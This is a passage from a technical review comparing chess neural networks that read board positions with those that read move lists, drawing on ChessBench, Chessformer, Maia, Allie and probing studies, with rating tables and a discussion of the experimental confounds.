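| AlphaZero, value network | Planes | One move ahead | 1992 | – | 82.0% |
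| AlphaZero | Planes | 400 simulations | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | Planes | No | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | Planes | One move ahead | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Planes | 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | FEN and moves | Yes | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | FEN and moves | Yes | 2935 | 2940 | 100.0% |

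The margins of error in the tournament column range from 15 to 25 points. This table lists planes for AlphaZero and Leela, where Ruoss and colleagues list "PGN".

Each pair of programs played 400 games from standard openings. Such a tournament gives only rating differences, so Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the 270M model the rating it had earned against bots on Lichess. That is why both ratings in its row are 2299. Other rows are a better check on whether the two scales match. Each Stockfish setting has nearly the same rating on both, but Leela with search is rated 238 points higher in the tournament than on Lichess.

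Some of the Lichess ratings are based on few games. The 270M model played 228 games in the bot pool, but Leela with search played 44 and Leela's policy network played 37. After 37 games, chance can move a rating by about 100 points in either direction. The 270M model's "grandmaster-level" rating of 2895 comes from 174 separate games against humans.

AlphaZero and Leela each appear twice without tree search because their networks have two outputs. The policy entry runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. The value entry looks one move ahead by evaluating the position after each legal move. It scores higher than the policy entry, by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

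The 270M ChessBench model, which has to work out the effect of each move itself, is level with Leela's policy network in the tournament and 119 Elo points behind Leela's value network.

Evaluating every move in turn with Leela's value network also took Ruoss and colleagues an average of 117 milliseconds per position, compared with 4 milliseconds for the policy network. The full search with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and earned 440 more points than the value network.

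Puzzle scores don't reliably predict playing strength. The 270M model solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search (95.4% against 95.6%), yet it was 171 points weaker in the tournament. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved more puzzles than AlphaZero's policy network, even though it reads only moves. It didn't play in the tournament, so we can't tell from these results which of the two would win a match.

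### A small move-reading model against the weakest Stockfish

Karvonen tested his two character-level models against Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting. The 50-million-parameter model scored 64% and the 25-million-parameter model 46%, counting a draw as half a point. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time.

The models accept at most 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 moves by each side. Karvonen therefore stopped games at move 90 and used Stockfish to evaluate the position. A side ahead by more than one pawn got the win, and anything closer counted as a draw.

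Converting the 64% score into a rating requires a rating for Stockfish level 0. Stockfish's developers put it at 1320, but with far more thinking time than the 0.1 seconds per move that Karvonen allowed. He had the fast version play slower copies of itself, and it still scored 45% against one with a hundred times as long, so he estimated its rating at about 1300. A 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 points, which would put the larger model near 1400. In a separate run of 5,000 games, with Stockfish limited to 100,000 positions per move instead of a fixed time, the same model scored 69.6%, which corresponds to a lead about 40 points larger.

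None of the ChessBench models played this opponent, so the gap between 1400 on Karvonen's scale and 2054 for the smallest ChessBench model on Lichess is only a rough measure of the difference in strength. A gap that large probably wouldn't disappear on a common scale, though.

### Why these ratings don't isolate the input

Against Lichess bots, the 270M ChessBench model is rated 544 points above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. If the two ratings were exact, it would score about 96% in a match between them. Reading the board may not explain this gap, because networks that read the same input can differ by almost as much.

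The 9M and 270M ChessBench models have the same input, labels and training games but are 274 points apart. AlphaZero and Leela both take planes as input and learned from the results of their own search, but their policy networks are 515 points apart. Changing only the training target changed the strength of a small ChessBench network by about 250 points or more.

The move-reading models differ from the ChessBench models in all of these factors. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is far larger than any other network in the table, at 175 billion parameters according to Monroe and colleagues, but it learned from general text. Karvonen's larger model has more than five times as many parameters as the 9M ChessBench model. Karvonen's model learned to continue games whose players had an average rating of 1690, while the ChessBench model learned Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move.

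A network's rating also depends on the pool of opponents. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (September 2024) took AlphaZero's ratings from the first version of the ChessBench paper, which gave 1620 for the policy network and 1853 for the value network. The October revision gave 1777 and 1992. Both versions fixed the 270M model's rating at 2299, and AlphaZero's network was presumably the same, so the rise of about 150 points probably comes from changes in the tournament and in the 270M model.

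Ruoss and colleagues present the other engines for context and say that some conclusions hold only within their own family of models, where they could keep everything else fixed.

### The same position in a different layout

Input format can matter even when two networks receive the same position. An early sign came when Ruoss and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which processes the board as an image, on the same labels as their 9M transformer. The convolutional network solved 17.3% of the puzzles, while the transformer solved 83.3%.

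The convolutional network received the whole board as a single grid of piece codes, whereas AlphaZero has a separate grid for each type of piece. This difference may explain part of the failure, but the architecture changed as well, and Ruoss and colleagues did little tuning. They expected a setup closer to AlphaZero's to do much better.

Experiments on square-token networks separate the factors more cleanly. In a transformer, each layer lets every token collect information from the others, a process called *attention*. For tokens i and j, the layer computes a score:

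eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here qᵢ (the *query*) and kⱼ (the *key*) are lists of d numbers that the layer computes from the contents of tokens i and j. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and token i then receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Each layer has several *attention heads* that do this in parallel, each with its own learned numbers.

This formula doesn't depend on where squares i and j are on the board. A network with only this formula couldn't tell a bishop's diagonal from a random set of squares, so its designers have to add a *position encoding*. Language models often use encodings that make nearby tokens matter more. This suits text better than chess, because a bishop on a1 can attack h8 but not a2.

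In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers compared three encodings in a 6-million-parameter network with one token per square:

- An **absolute** encoding adds a learned list of numbers to each token, according to its square. The network then has to work out from these numbers which squares are related.
- A **relative bias** adds a learned number to eᵢⱼ that depends on how many files and ranks separate the two squares. A head can use this to favour squares a knight's move away, for example, but the bonus is the same whether or not a knight is there.
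- The third encoding is a scheme that Peter Shaw and two co-authors published in 2018. It adds learned vectors for each pair of squares to the query and the key, and another to the information that token i receives.

The Shaw score is:

eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ + aᵢⱼ) · (kⱼ + bᵢⱼ) / √d

Multiplying out the brackets gives qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·bᵢⱼ + aᵢⱼ·kⱼ + aᵢⱼ·bᵢⱼ. The last term depends only on the two squares, like a relative bias. The second also depends on the contents of token i, so a head can attend along diagonals when square i holds a bishop and along files when it holds a rook. The third depends on the two squares and the contents of square j. These extra vectors would require a lot of computation for a long text, but with only 64 tokens the extra computation is negligible.

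Chessformer (Monroe et al., May 2026) repeated the test with a new encoding, *Geometric Attention Bias* (GAB), in networks of about 4 million parameters. In the table, policy accuracy is how often the network's first choice matched the move in the stored self-play data. The two studies used different data, so their results can be compared only within a column.

| Position encoding | Policy accuracy (2024) | Policy accuracy (2026) | Puzzles solved (2026) | Elo (2026) |
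|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 57.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Relative bias | 58.2% | 57.5% | 63.2% | +40 |
| Shaw | 59.3% | – | – | – |
| GAB | – | 58.5% | 64.2% | +83 |

The Shaw encoding added 1.8 points of policy accuracy over the absolute one, slightly more than the roughly 1.5 points that Monroe and Chalmers found from doubling a network of this size. In the 2026 test, a GAB network with 2.5 million parameters matched an absolute-encoding network with 3.7 million while doing about 60% of the arithmetic. The 83-point rating gain corresponds to an expected score of about 62%, and each rating has a margin of error of 18 points.

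These networks trained on the same games and targets and received the same position, so the gain comes from the encoding. It is unclear whether the gain would be as large in a network of 200 million parameters, because a bigger network might learn more of the board's geometry by itself.

### How Chessformer adapts to the position

GAB lets the bias between two squares depend on the whole position. In a blocked position, for example, distant squares have less to do with each other than in an open one. Each layer first compresses its 64 tokens into a short summary of the board. From this summary it computes a set of mixing weights m for each attention head. The network also has a collection of learned *templates* T, each a 64 × 64 table with one number for every pair of squares, which all its layers share. The head adds a weighted mixture of the templates to its scores:

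eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Σₜ mₜ Tₜ(i, j)

The same pair of squares can therefore receive a strong bias in the opening and a weak one in the endgame. The Shaw encoding adapts to the contents of the two tokens, whereas GAB adapts to a summary of all 64. Monroe and colleagues didn't include the Shaw encoding in their 2026 test, so it's still unclear which works better.

Chessformer's output also follows the layout of the board. The network computes a query for each possible starting square and a key for each possible landing square, then scores all 4,096 pairs with the same kind of dot product. These pairs cover every move except promotions, which need an extra number to distinguish between queen, rook, bishop and knight. A ChessBench model, by contrast, has to learn what each of its 1,968 move symbols means.

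Leela-CF, the largest network trained for playing strength, has 191 million parameters. Monroe and colleagues compared it with the ChessBench models and with Leela-CNN, a 195-million-parameter convolutional network that the Leela project had used in tournaments. CF-240M is the largest network from the 2024 paper, which used the Shaw encoding. Both papers fixed the rating of the 270M ChessBench model at 2299.

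| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench 270M | 2299 (±36) | 94.2% | 427 |
| CF-240M, policy (2024) | 2347 (±10) | 93.5% | 12.8 |
| CF-240M, value (2024) | 2385 (±10) | 97.6% | 256 |
| Leela-CNN, policy | 2096 (±40) | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela-CNN, value | 2168 (±36) | 92.5% | 249 |
| Leela-CF, policy (2026) | 2374 (±37) | 93.5% | 7.6 |
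| Leela-CF, value (2026) | 2466 (±36) | 97.2% | 152 |

Leela-CF's policy version is rated 75 points higher than the 270M ChessBench model, although it picks a move in one pass and solves slightly fewer puzzles. Its value version is rated 167 points higher than the ChessBench model. Leela-CF is newer than CF-240M, has fewer parameters and needs fewer operations, but its policy version's rating lead over CF-240M's is within the margin of error.

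The 2024 paper describes CF-240M as matching the 270M ChessBench model with 30 times less computation. Most of that reduction comes from CF-240M outputting all its move preferences in one pass, rather than from how the board is laid out. Both papers assume 20 legal moves per position, so the ChessBench model's 427 billion operations cover 20 passes of about 21 billion each. One pass of CF-240M takes 12.8 billion, a reduction of 1.7 times per pass.

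The explanation for the ChessBench models' lower rating is also doubtful. Monroe and colleagues attribute it to rotary position embeddings, which weaken attention between tokens far apart in the text. Opposite corners of the board would then barely interact, even though they share a diagonal. But Ruoss and colleagues write that they used learned position encodings, which have no such built-in decay. These resemble the absolute encoding in the tests above, which was the weakest there, but by only 83 points.

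Other differences could account for the rest. Chessformer learned from Leela's search and reads seven earlier positions. CF-240M trained on 500 million self-play games, fifty times the number of games in ChessBench. The ChessBench models learned from Stockfish searches of only 50 milliseconds, and their design was deliberately generic.

Monroe and colleagues also tested Leela-CF inside the full Leela engine, where it guides a tree search. With equal time for both networks, they played 2,000 games at each of three time controls. Leela-CF gained 112, 111 and 105 points over Leela-CNN (each ±7). Fourteen months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to version 17, gained about 46 points in a similar test.

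Without search, the same two networks were 278 points apart when choosing moves by policy. The gap was smaller with search, which suggests that search makes up for some of a weaker network's mistakes, though strong engines also draw more often, which narrows the gap too. Leela, using other Chessformer networks that were all weaker than Leela-CF, beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11, a 32-engine knockout, and won two Swiss-system events run by the same organisers.

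### Features the network could have worked out itself

Designers can also add facts to a network's input that are already implicit in it. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, which Johannes Czech and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in August 2024, started with 39 input planes. They removed the planes for the side's colour and the move number and added 15 others. The new planes include a mask for each player showing all of that player's pieces, a checkerboard pattern, the pieces giving check, the material difference between the players, the material of the player to move, and a flag for bishops of opposite colours.

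The new planes contain only information that can be worked out from the old ones, such as the material balance, which the network could have found by counting the pieces. The change still gained 97 points, with a margin of 30. The network's accuracy in predicting moves barely changed (58.63% to 58.67%), but its error in predicting results fell, so the extra features seem to have helped mainly with judging positions.

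The researchers also replaced AlphaZero's single expected result with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, plus a prediction of the number of half-moves left in the game. This gained 33 points, with a margin of 19. With both changes, their reimplementation of AlphaZero gained up to 180 points. That is more than the sum of the two separate gains, but the margins are too wide to tell whether the changes reinforce each other.

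All of these ratings come from games in which the networks used tree search. The networks were trained on about a million games between human players rated above 2200. The ratings can't be combined with the searchless ratings above, but they show that the input and the training target both affect playing strength when the position is the same.

The 2023 paper also concluded that its feature changes did more for chess than a switch to transformers. A transformer designed for images was so slow that, with equal time per move, it played worse than the convolutional network, and a hybrid of the two gained only about 30 points. Leela-CF's 2026 results qualify that conclusion, because a transformer built around the 64 squares beat a convolutional network of the same size with equal search time.

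### General-purpose language models in 2026

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's results date from 2024, and newer models have very different abilities. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) tested a range of models on 559 Lichess puzzles. The prompt gave the position as a FEN string and listed the legal moves, so these models were reading the board, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which read PGN. The table shows their results with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. A *token* is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

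| Model | Tokens written per move | Puzzles solved | Illegal or unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 0.6% |
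| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 1.1% |

The three best models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering and may be comparing continuations in that text, so they are a poor match for a searchless network. The models that answer in about a dozen tokens are closer to searchless play, and they solved between 5.8% and 26.3%.

Lesort and colleagues left the most expensive models off the list because they wanted a benchmark that was cheap to run, so the list gives a lower bound on what general-purpose models could do in 2026. The 55.4% is also not directly comparable with the 66.5% that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored in 2024, because the newer set spreads its puzzles evenly over difficulty and length, and every puzzle rated above 2000 requires three to five correct moves in a row.

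The percentage of puzzles a network solves also doesn't give its playing rating, since a full game requires dozens of sound moves in positions with no winning tactic. Lesort and colleagues warn against treating the puzzles' difficulty ratings as an estimate of a model's strength.

Training a language model further on chess doesn't necessarily close the gap. Lesort and colleagues cite an experiment by Hwang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, stalled once the models could solve 25–30% of puzzles. Hwang and colleagues suspected that their starting models couldn't keep track of the position well enough to improve further.

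## Does reading the board instead of the moves make a network better?

The direct test is to train the same network twice, once on move lists and once on positions, and change nothing else. In October 2025, Junkin and Nathanson came fairly close. They used the same architecture for both formats, with Stockfish as the teacher, but several other things changed along with the input. Networks that predict human moves provide another kind of evidence, because they share a target but some read boards and others read moves.

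### One architecture, two formats

Junkin and Nathanson trained two networks from scratch, both with the 50-million-parameter design that Karvonen had used. One learned to continue games written in PGN, and the other learned to output Stockfish's best move from a FEN string. Both trained for 200,000 steps with the same batch size and settings. They also fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama language model on FEN.

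The main question was whether it is better to give a model with a causal mask the board as text or to turn the board into a sequence of moves first. A board has no natural reading order, so a masked model loses something when it reads one as text.

| | PGN network | FEN network | Llama on FEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 million | 50 million | 1.3 billion |
| Causal mask | Yes | No | Yes |
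| Picks Stockfish's best move | 40% | Over 60% | 58% |
| Estimated Elo | 2000 | 2680 | 2630 |

All three networks chose legal moves almost every time. The Elo estimates come from games against eleven settings of Stockfish, with assumed ratings from 1320 to 2788. By these estimates, the FEN network would score about 98% against the PGN network.

The FEN network's accuracy is believable, because Ruoss and colleagues' behavioural cloning network, less than a fifth of its size, picked Stockfish's top move 56.7% of the time. Llama's skill came almost entirely from the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama picked the best move 0.6% of the time, which is worse than choosing a legal move at random.

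The Elo estimates are less reliable than the accuracy scores. Junkin and Nathanson write that Llama is about 500 points stronger than the PGN network, but the gap between their own ratings is 630. They also rate the PGN network 2000 as White and 1301 overall, because it lost every game as Black, but elsewhere they state that it played only White.

It is also unclear which FEN network was rated 2680. The description of the training gives Karvonen's design with the mask removed, but the appendix on ratings attributes the model to Ruoss and colleagues. If the rated network had the ChessBench design, the two networks in the Elo comparison differed in architecture as well as input.

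The same appendix says this network fell short of a published rating of 2895 because it was trained for less time. But 2895 is the rating that the 270M ChessBench model earned against humans on Lichess, so the two ratings come from different pools of opponents.

### The case for the board is about computation

Junkin and Nathanson suspect the gap comes from the extra step of computing G, the function that turns a move list into a position.

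The move list, though, contains more information than the board. A move-reading network can apply G to get the board and then follow any rule that a board-reading network could learn. With unlimited capacity and training data, it could therefore always do at least as well, and it could do slightly better because it can detect a threefold repetition. Junkin and Nathanson accept this point and describe the FEN network as learning a slightly suboptimal way to play.

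The argument for reading the board has to rest on limited capacity. A network of fixed size that reads moves uses some of its layers and parameters to work out the position, which leaves fewer for choosing a move. How much this matters depends on how much capacity the task takes up. Move-reading networks do learn to track the pieces, so they have enough capacity for it, but we can't infer from this how much playing strength they lose.

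In depth experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, board-reading networks improved between four layers and eight but not between eight and sixteen. If a move-reading network uses a few early layers to reconstruct the board, this might noticeably weaken a shallow network but hardly affect a deep one. This is a guess by analogy.

The burden of G should also matter less as networks grow. Junkin and Nathanson compared the two formats at only one size, so their results can't show whether the gap narrows with size.

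### What changed along with the input

The two small networks learned from very different games. The PGN network trained on about a billion games in which full-strength Stockfish always played White against engines rated between 1200 and 3100. The FEN network trained on ChessBench, whose positions come from human games and are labeled with Stockfish's preferred move for whichever side is to move.

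As a result, about half of the moves the PGN network learned to predict were Black's, many of them poor. Accurately predicting Black's move may well mean choosing a bad one, which probably explains why the network lost all its games as Black. White was also usually the stronger side, so the network would have seen few positions in which White had to defend.

Whole games also repeat the same openings many times, whereas ChessBench contains no duplicate positions. Restoring the repetition lowered a 9M ChessBench network's best-move accuracy by about 15 points. That drop is about three-quarters of the gap between the PGN and FEN networks, even though the input format stayed the same.

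The accuracy scores probably also come from different test positions, and the best move is easier to find in some positions than in others. ChessBench stores positions without the moves that led to them, and Junkin and Nathanson describe separate PGN and FEN test data for their two small networks. If the PGN test included positions with Black to move, the PGN network would also have lost accuracy by correctly imitating weak engines.

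Junkin and Nathanson also report a much higher loss for the PGN network. This comparison looks unfair at first, because the PGN loss adds up several terms for each move, one per character, while the FEN loss has a single term. But the sum is the right quantity to use, since the probability of a move is the product of the probabilities of its characters:

−log P(Nf6) = −log P(N) − log P(f | N) − log P(6 | Nf)

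Both losses therefore measure how unexpected a whole move was, but on different moves. A weak engine's move is harder to predict than Stockfish's first choice, so even an ideal predictor would have a higher loss on the PGN games.

The causal mask is another difference between the small networks. Llama's 58% suggests that the mask does little harm, but Llama has 26 times as many parameters as the FEN network and was pretrained on a large body of text. Its prompt also lists the legal moves after the FEN, so every token in that list can attend to the entire board, which avoids much of the mask's restriction.

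Another of their models makes it harder to rule out the mask as a factor. They fine-tuned Pythia, a pretrained language model with 140 million parameters, in much the same way. It won games against only the six weakest Stockfish settings, the strongest of which they rate at 2203, and lost heavily overall. Pythia trained with smaller batches, so the mask may not be the cause of its weak play. Even so, a masked network nearly three times the size of the PGN network can read the board and still play far below 2630.

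A few of the differences favour the PGN network. It played only White, which has the small advantage of moving first. It also learned from dozens of moves in each game, whereas the FEN network learned from one move per position, so the PGN network got more labels from the same number of training steps.

Each network had only one training run, which took about three weeks. Random variation between runs probably couldn't produce a 20-point gap in accuracy, but it might explain the small difference between Llama and the FEN network.

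The choice of training games may also make a large difference. Karvonen's original network had the same design as Junkin and Nathanson's PGN version and also read PGN, but it learned from human games. Its results against the weakest Stockfish setting imply a rating of about 1400, while Junkin and Nathanson's version learned from engine games and reached 2000 as White. Test conditions differed, so the 600-point difference is rough, but it is nearly as large as the 680 points between the PGN and FEN networks.

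The 680 points probably overstate the benefit of reading the board, because the biggest differences in the training data favour the FEN network. Some benefit is still likely, since the PGN network has to do extra work that helps little when the goal is to find Stockfish's move, but these runs can't show how large the benefit is.

### Networks that predict people

Maia, Allie and their successors all learn to predict the move that a human played. Maia is also a useful test of the training target because it kept the network framework used by AlphaZero and Leela but trained on human games instead of self-play (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). Each of the nine Maia networks learned from 12 million games.

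On games between players rated around 1900, the best Maia network matched 52.9% of the human moves and the strongest version of Leela matched 46.0%. The best version of Stockfish, limited to looking 15 half-moves ahead, matched 41.1%. Maia and Leela both read the board, so Maia's seven-point gain over Leela comes mostly from changing what the network is trained to predict.

The change also affected whose moves the networks predicted best. Leela's accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings, but each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near those it had learned from.

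Zhang and colleagues later built a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. It excludes the opening moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. Monroe and colleagues used the same test set for Maia-3, so networks with different inputs can be compared directly. In the table, Maia stands for whichever of the nine networks is closest to the player's rating.

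| Network | Input | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | Board | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | Current board | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie (2024) | Moves | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Moves | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small (2026) | Current and seven earlier boards | 5 million | 55.4% |
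| Maia-3, medium (2026) | Current and seven earlier boards | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Current and seven earlier boards | 79 million | 57.1% |

The margin of error is 0.1 points for each score. Allie, Maia-2 and Maia-3 also receive the ratings of both players.

In 2024, these results seemed to favour reading moves. Allie was about four points ahead of Maia, and even GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did better than the board-reading networks. Zhang and colleagues wrote that using the move history is more effective for predicting human behaviour.

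But Allie had other advantages over Maia. It trained on 91 million games across the full range of ratings. Maia's strongest network trained on games by players rated around 1900, so it was predicting moves by much stronger players than those it had learned from. A single network that takes the ratings as input can also apply what it learns from one group of players to another.

In 2026, the board-reading networks moved ahead. Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie, although Allie has more than four times as many parameters and uses tree search. The smallest version of Maia-3 comes within 0.3 percentage points of Allie without search, with about a seventieth of the parameters. Maia-3's lead over Allie grows with the players' ratings, reaching up to five points for very strong players.

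This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the board either. Maia-3 trained on blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, while Allie trained on games only from 2022. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie's accuracy was limited mainly by the number of training games and that doubling the network's size had little effect. More games might explain part of Maia-3's lead. Its architecture, which Monroe and colleagues designed for the chessboard, probably explains another part. At 5 million parameters, replacing their position encoding with a simpler one lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points.

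Allie and Maia also played against people on Lichess, each set to match its opponent's strength. Against opponents rated about 2500, both played well below that level, with estimated ratings of 2136 for Allie without search and 2138 for Maia. Allie did better when it was set to imitate a 2500-rated player and always chose its most probable move, but it reached only 2260.

Allie and Maia nearly tie, which suggests that when both networks learn from people, changing the input doesn't have to produce a gap like the one between the PGN and FEN networks. This evidence is limited because Allie is much larger and Maia's strongest network learned from players rated far below 2500.

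### What earlier moves reveal about a player

The reason history helps to predict people is that they don't choose moves from the position alone. For a perfect player, the earlier moves matter only for rules such as threefold repetition. For any other purpose, the probability of a move m after a move list p would depend only on the position:

P(m | p) = P(m | G(p))

A person's most likely next move can depend on the earlier moves as well as the current position. Suppose a bishop is attacking White's queen. If the bishop has just moved there, White will probably notice the threat. If it has been there for two moves and White has done nothing, White may have overlooked it and may do so again.

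The best measurement comes from Monroe and colleagues, who varied how many earlier positions they gave their 5-million-parameter network. It matched 54.0% of human moves with no earlier positions and 55.4% with either seven or thirty-one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had already found that giving Maia the previous twelve half-moves produced a gain of about three points.

In the test by Monroe and colleagues, most of the gain from history came in games between low-rated players, and it shrank steadily as ratings rose. A larger network, by contrast, helped most with strong players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are inconsistent and so hard for any network to predict, while strong players are consistent but it takes a more capable network to model their reasoning. They don't explain why history helps more with weaker players. Perhaps weaker players react more to the last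 move, while stronger players examine the whole board each time.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) left game history out of *Maia-2*. They argued that a chess position contains almost everything that matters for future decisions, and that the effects of history on people were "anecdotally small". Reading one board also reduced the computation needed for training and let the network work on puzzles and other positions without a game history.

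The later results suggest that leaving out the history made Maia-2 less accurate. On the test set that Tang and colleagues made, Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves on average, 1.9 points more than the best of the original Maia networks. Including the history might have added nearly another 1.9 points. On the blitz test in the table above, Maia-2's lead over Maia is only 0.4 points, possibly because Maia-2 trained on slower games.

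Later papers disagree about what the original Maia reads. Tang and colleagues write that earlier models used the six most recent positions, while Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no history. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg state that they gave it twelve half-moves. If the blitz test supplied only the current position, Maia's 51.6% could be about three points too low, which would erase most of Allie's lead.

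The test of history length also helps explain the gap between board-reading networks and Allie. Without any history, the 5-million-parameter network was 1.7 points behind Allie. Adding seven earlier positions closed 1.4 points of that gap, so a board-reading network can get most of the benefit of the past without reading a move list. Using 31 positions was no better than using seven, which suggests that the rest of the game adds little. A larger network might make better use of a long history, but Monroe and colleagues tested history length only at the smallest size.

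A full record of the game should clearly help with repetitions. When a human made a move that completed a threefold repetition, Allie predicted it 92.0% of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct 92.8% and Maia 87.0%. The order is as expected, but these moves are so rare that the margins of error, around five points, overlap.

The value of a move list depends on the training target. A network that predicts people's moves can use information that the current board lacks, which partly makes up for having to reconstruct the position. A network that predicts Stockfish's evaluation of a position gains almost nothing from knowing the earlier moves. Junkin and Nathanson's PGN network could have used the move history to guess how strong Black's engine was, but this would have helped it predict Black's moves, and the games behind its 2000 rating tested it as White.

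### The same prompt with a board, a game or both

With general-purpose language models, it is easy to change the input and keep the model the same. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts for two 2024 models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. One prompt gave the position as FEN, another gave the game so far as PGN, and a third gave both.

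The models were trained with reinforcement learning on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The reward for each answer was the winning chance that the 270M ChessBench model predicted for the chosen move. All three prompts led to similar puzzle scores, and combining the two formats made almost no difference.

The models may have been too weak for the input format to show any effect, so this result may not be evidence that the format doesn't matter. In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues gave several untrained models a FEN string and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting FEN. The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama all scored 0%. A model that fails this test is unlikely to reconstruct a position from a whole game, and it may not understand FEN strings well enough to benefit from them.

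Every prompt also listed the legal moves, which give information about the board. In SAN, an x marks a capture, a plus sign a check and a hash sign checkmate. One example prompt lists Qg7# as a legal move, so a model could solve that puzzle by choosing the move with the hash sign and ignoring the position.

Two other results fit the idea that the models relied on this list. Neither model learned anything useful without it, and the models did much worse when Hwang and colleagues wrote the moves in UCI instead of SAN. The researchers suspect that UCI was rarer in the text the models had learned from, which is plausible. But UCI also lacks SAN's symbols for captures, checks and mates, so the switch removed useful hints too.

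The newer models that Lesort and colleagues tested in 2026 received only FEN strings, so their much higher scores don't show whether stronger language models would do better with FEN or PGN. The format might matter less to a model that can follow a game accurately, because it can reconstruct the board from the moves, or it might matter more, because the model can finally use the board it receives.

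### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A clean test would use complete games, so that every position comes with both a FEN string and the moves that led to it. Two networks of the same size and design would learn to predict the same label for each position, one from the FEN and the other from the move list. Both would use the same output format, such as one token per move. The move-list network would make only one prediction, at the end of the list, so neither network would need a causal mask. The test would compare the networks on the same positions and in games played as both White and Black, and would repeat the training several times.

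A third network that receives both the FEN and the move list would separate two explanations for any difference between the first two. If it beat the network that reads only FEN, the earlier moves would contain useful information. If it beat the network that reads only moves, part of that network's weakness would come from having to work out the board. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether that part of the weakness shrinks as networks grow.

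The training target would need to vary as well, because history helps to predict people but does little for predicting an engine. A basic version would therefore have four combinations:

| | Label is the human's move | Label is Stockfish's action-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the moves | Allie | No network so far |
| Reads one position | Maia-2 | ChessBench models |

The cell is empty only for the systems compared so far. Junkin and Nathanson's PGN network comes closest to filling it, but it learned the moves engines played rather than a value for every legal move. It is unknown whether a move-reading model would gain as much from switching to values as the small ChessBench network did.

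None of these studies isolates the effect of the input. Junkin and Nathanson also changed the training games and the mask. Monroe and colleagues' comparison of history lengths is well controlled, but all their networks read boards. Hwang and colleagues changed only the prompt, but their models had learned too little chess for the result to mean much.

A network that learns only from the last move of each list needs a separate pass for every position, which removes the main advantage of move lists. Researchers would therefore also have to compare the formats with equal computing time.

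However, the part of the missing experiment that takes the most computation, labelling positions with Stockfish, has already been done for ChessBench. The positions came from games on Lichess, which publishes its games. In principle, a researcher could match the positions to their games and train a move-reading network on the same labels without running Stockfish again.

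## How does a network that reads only moves work out the board?

In 2024, Karvonen trained networks from random weights on games fed in one character at a time, without giving them the rules. At least 99.6% of the moves they chose were legal. Memory alone can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 of their games, every one had reached a sequence by the tenth move that appears nowhere in the training data. To move legally in a new game, a network needs some record of where the pieces stand. It can only get that record from the moves, so it has to compute something like G, the function that turns a move list into a position.

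### Reading the pieces from the activations

At each character, every layer of Karvonen's networks produces a list of 512 numbers. For each layer and each square, he trained a linear probe that takes this list and outputs a probability for each of the square's 13 possible contents: nothing, or one of six piece types from either side.

P = softmax(A · W)

Here W is a 512 × 13 table of weights that the probe learns, and softmax turns the 13 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others. The network had not trained on any of these games.

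Karvonen's best probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer network. As a control, he trained the same probes on networks that still had their random starting weights, and these reached about 75%. A probe can guess many squares correctly without knowing the game, because at least half the squares are always empty and many pieces stay close to home. Scores for single pieces show the difference between trained and untrained networks better. Karvonen uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a probe misses a piece or reports one that isn't there. For the mover's own knights, it was 0.997 in the trained 16-layer network and 0.499 in the untrained one.

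An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square in every four boards. If the errors were independent, only about 77% of boards would be right on all 64 squares. Errors probably cluster in the same difficult positions, which would make the true share higher.

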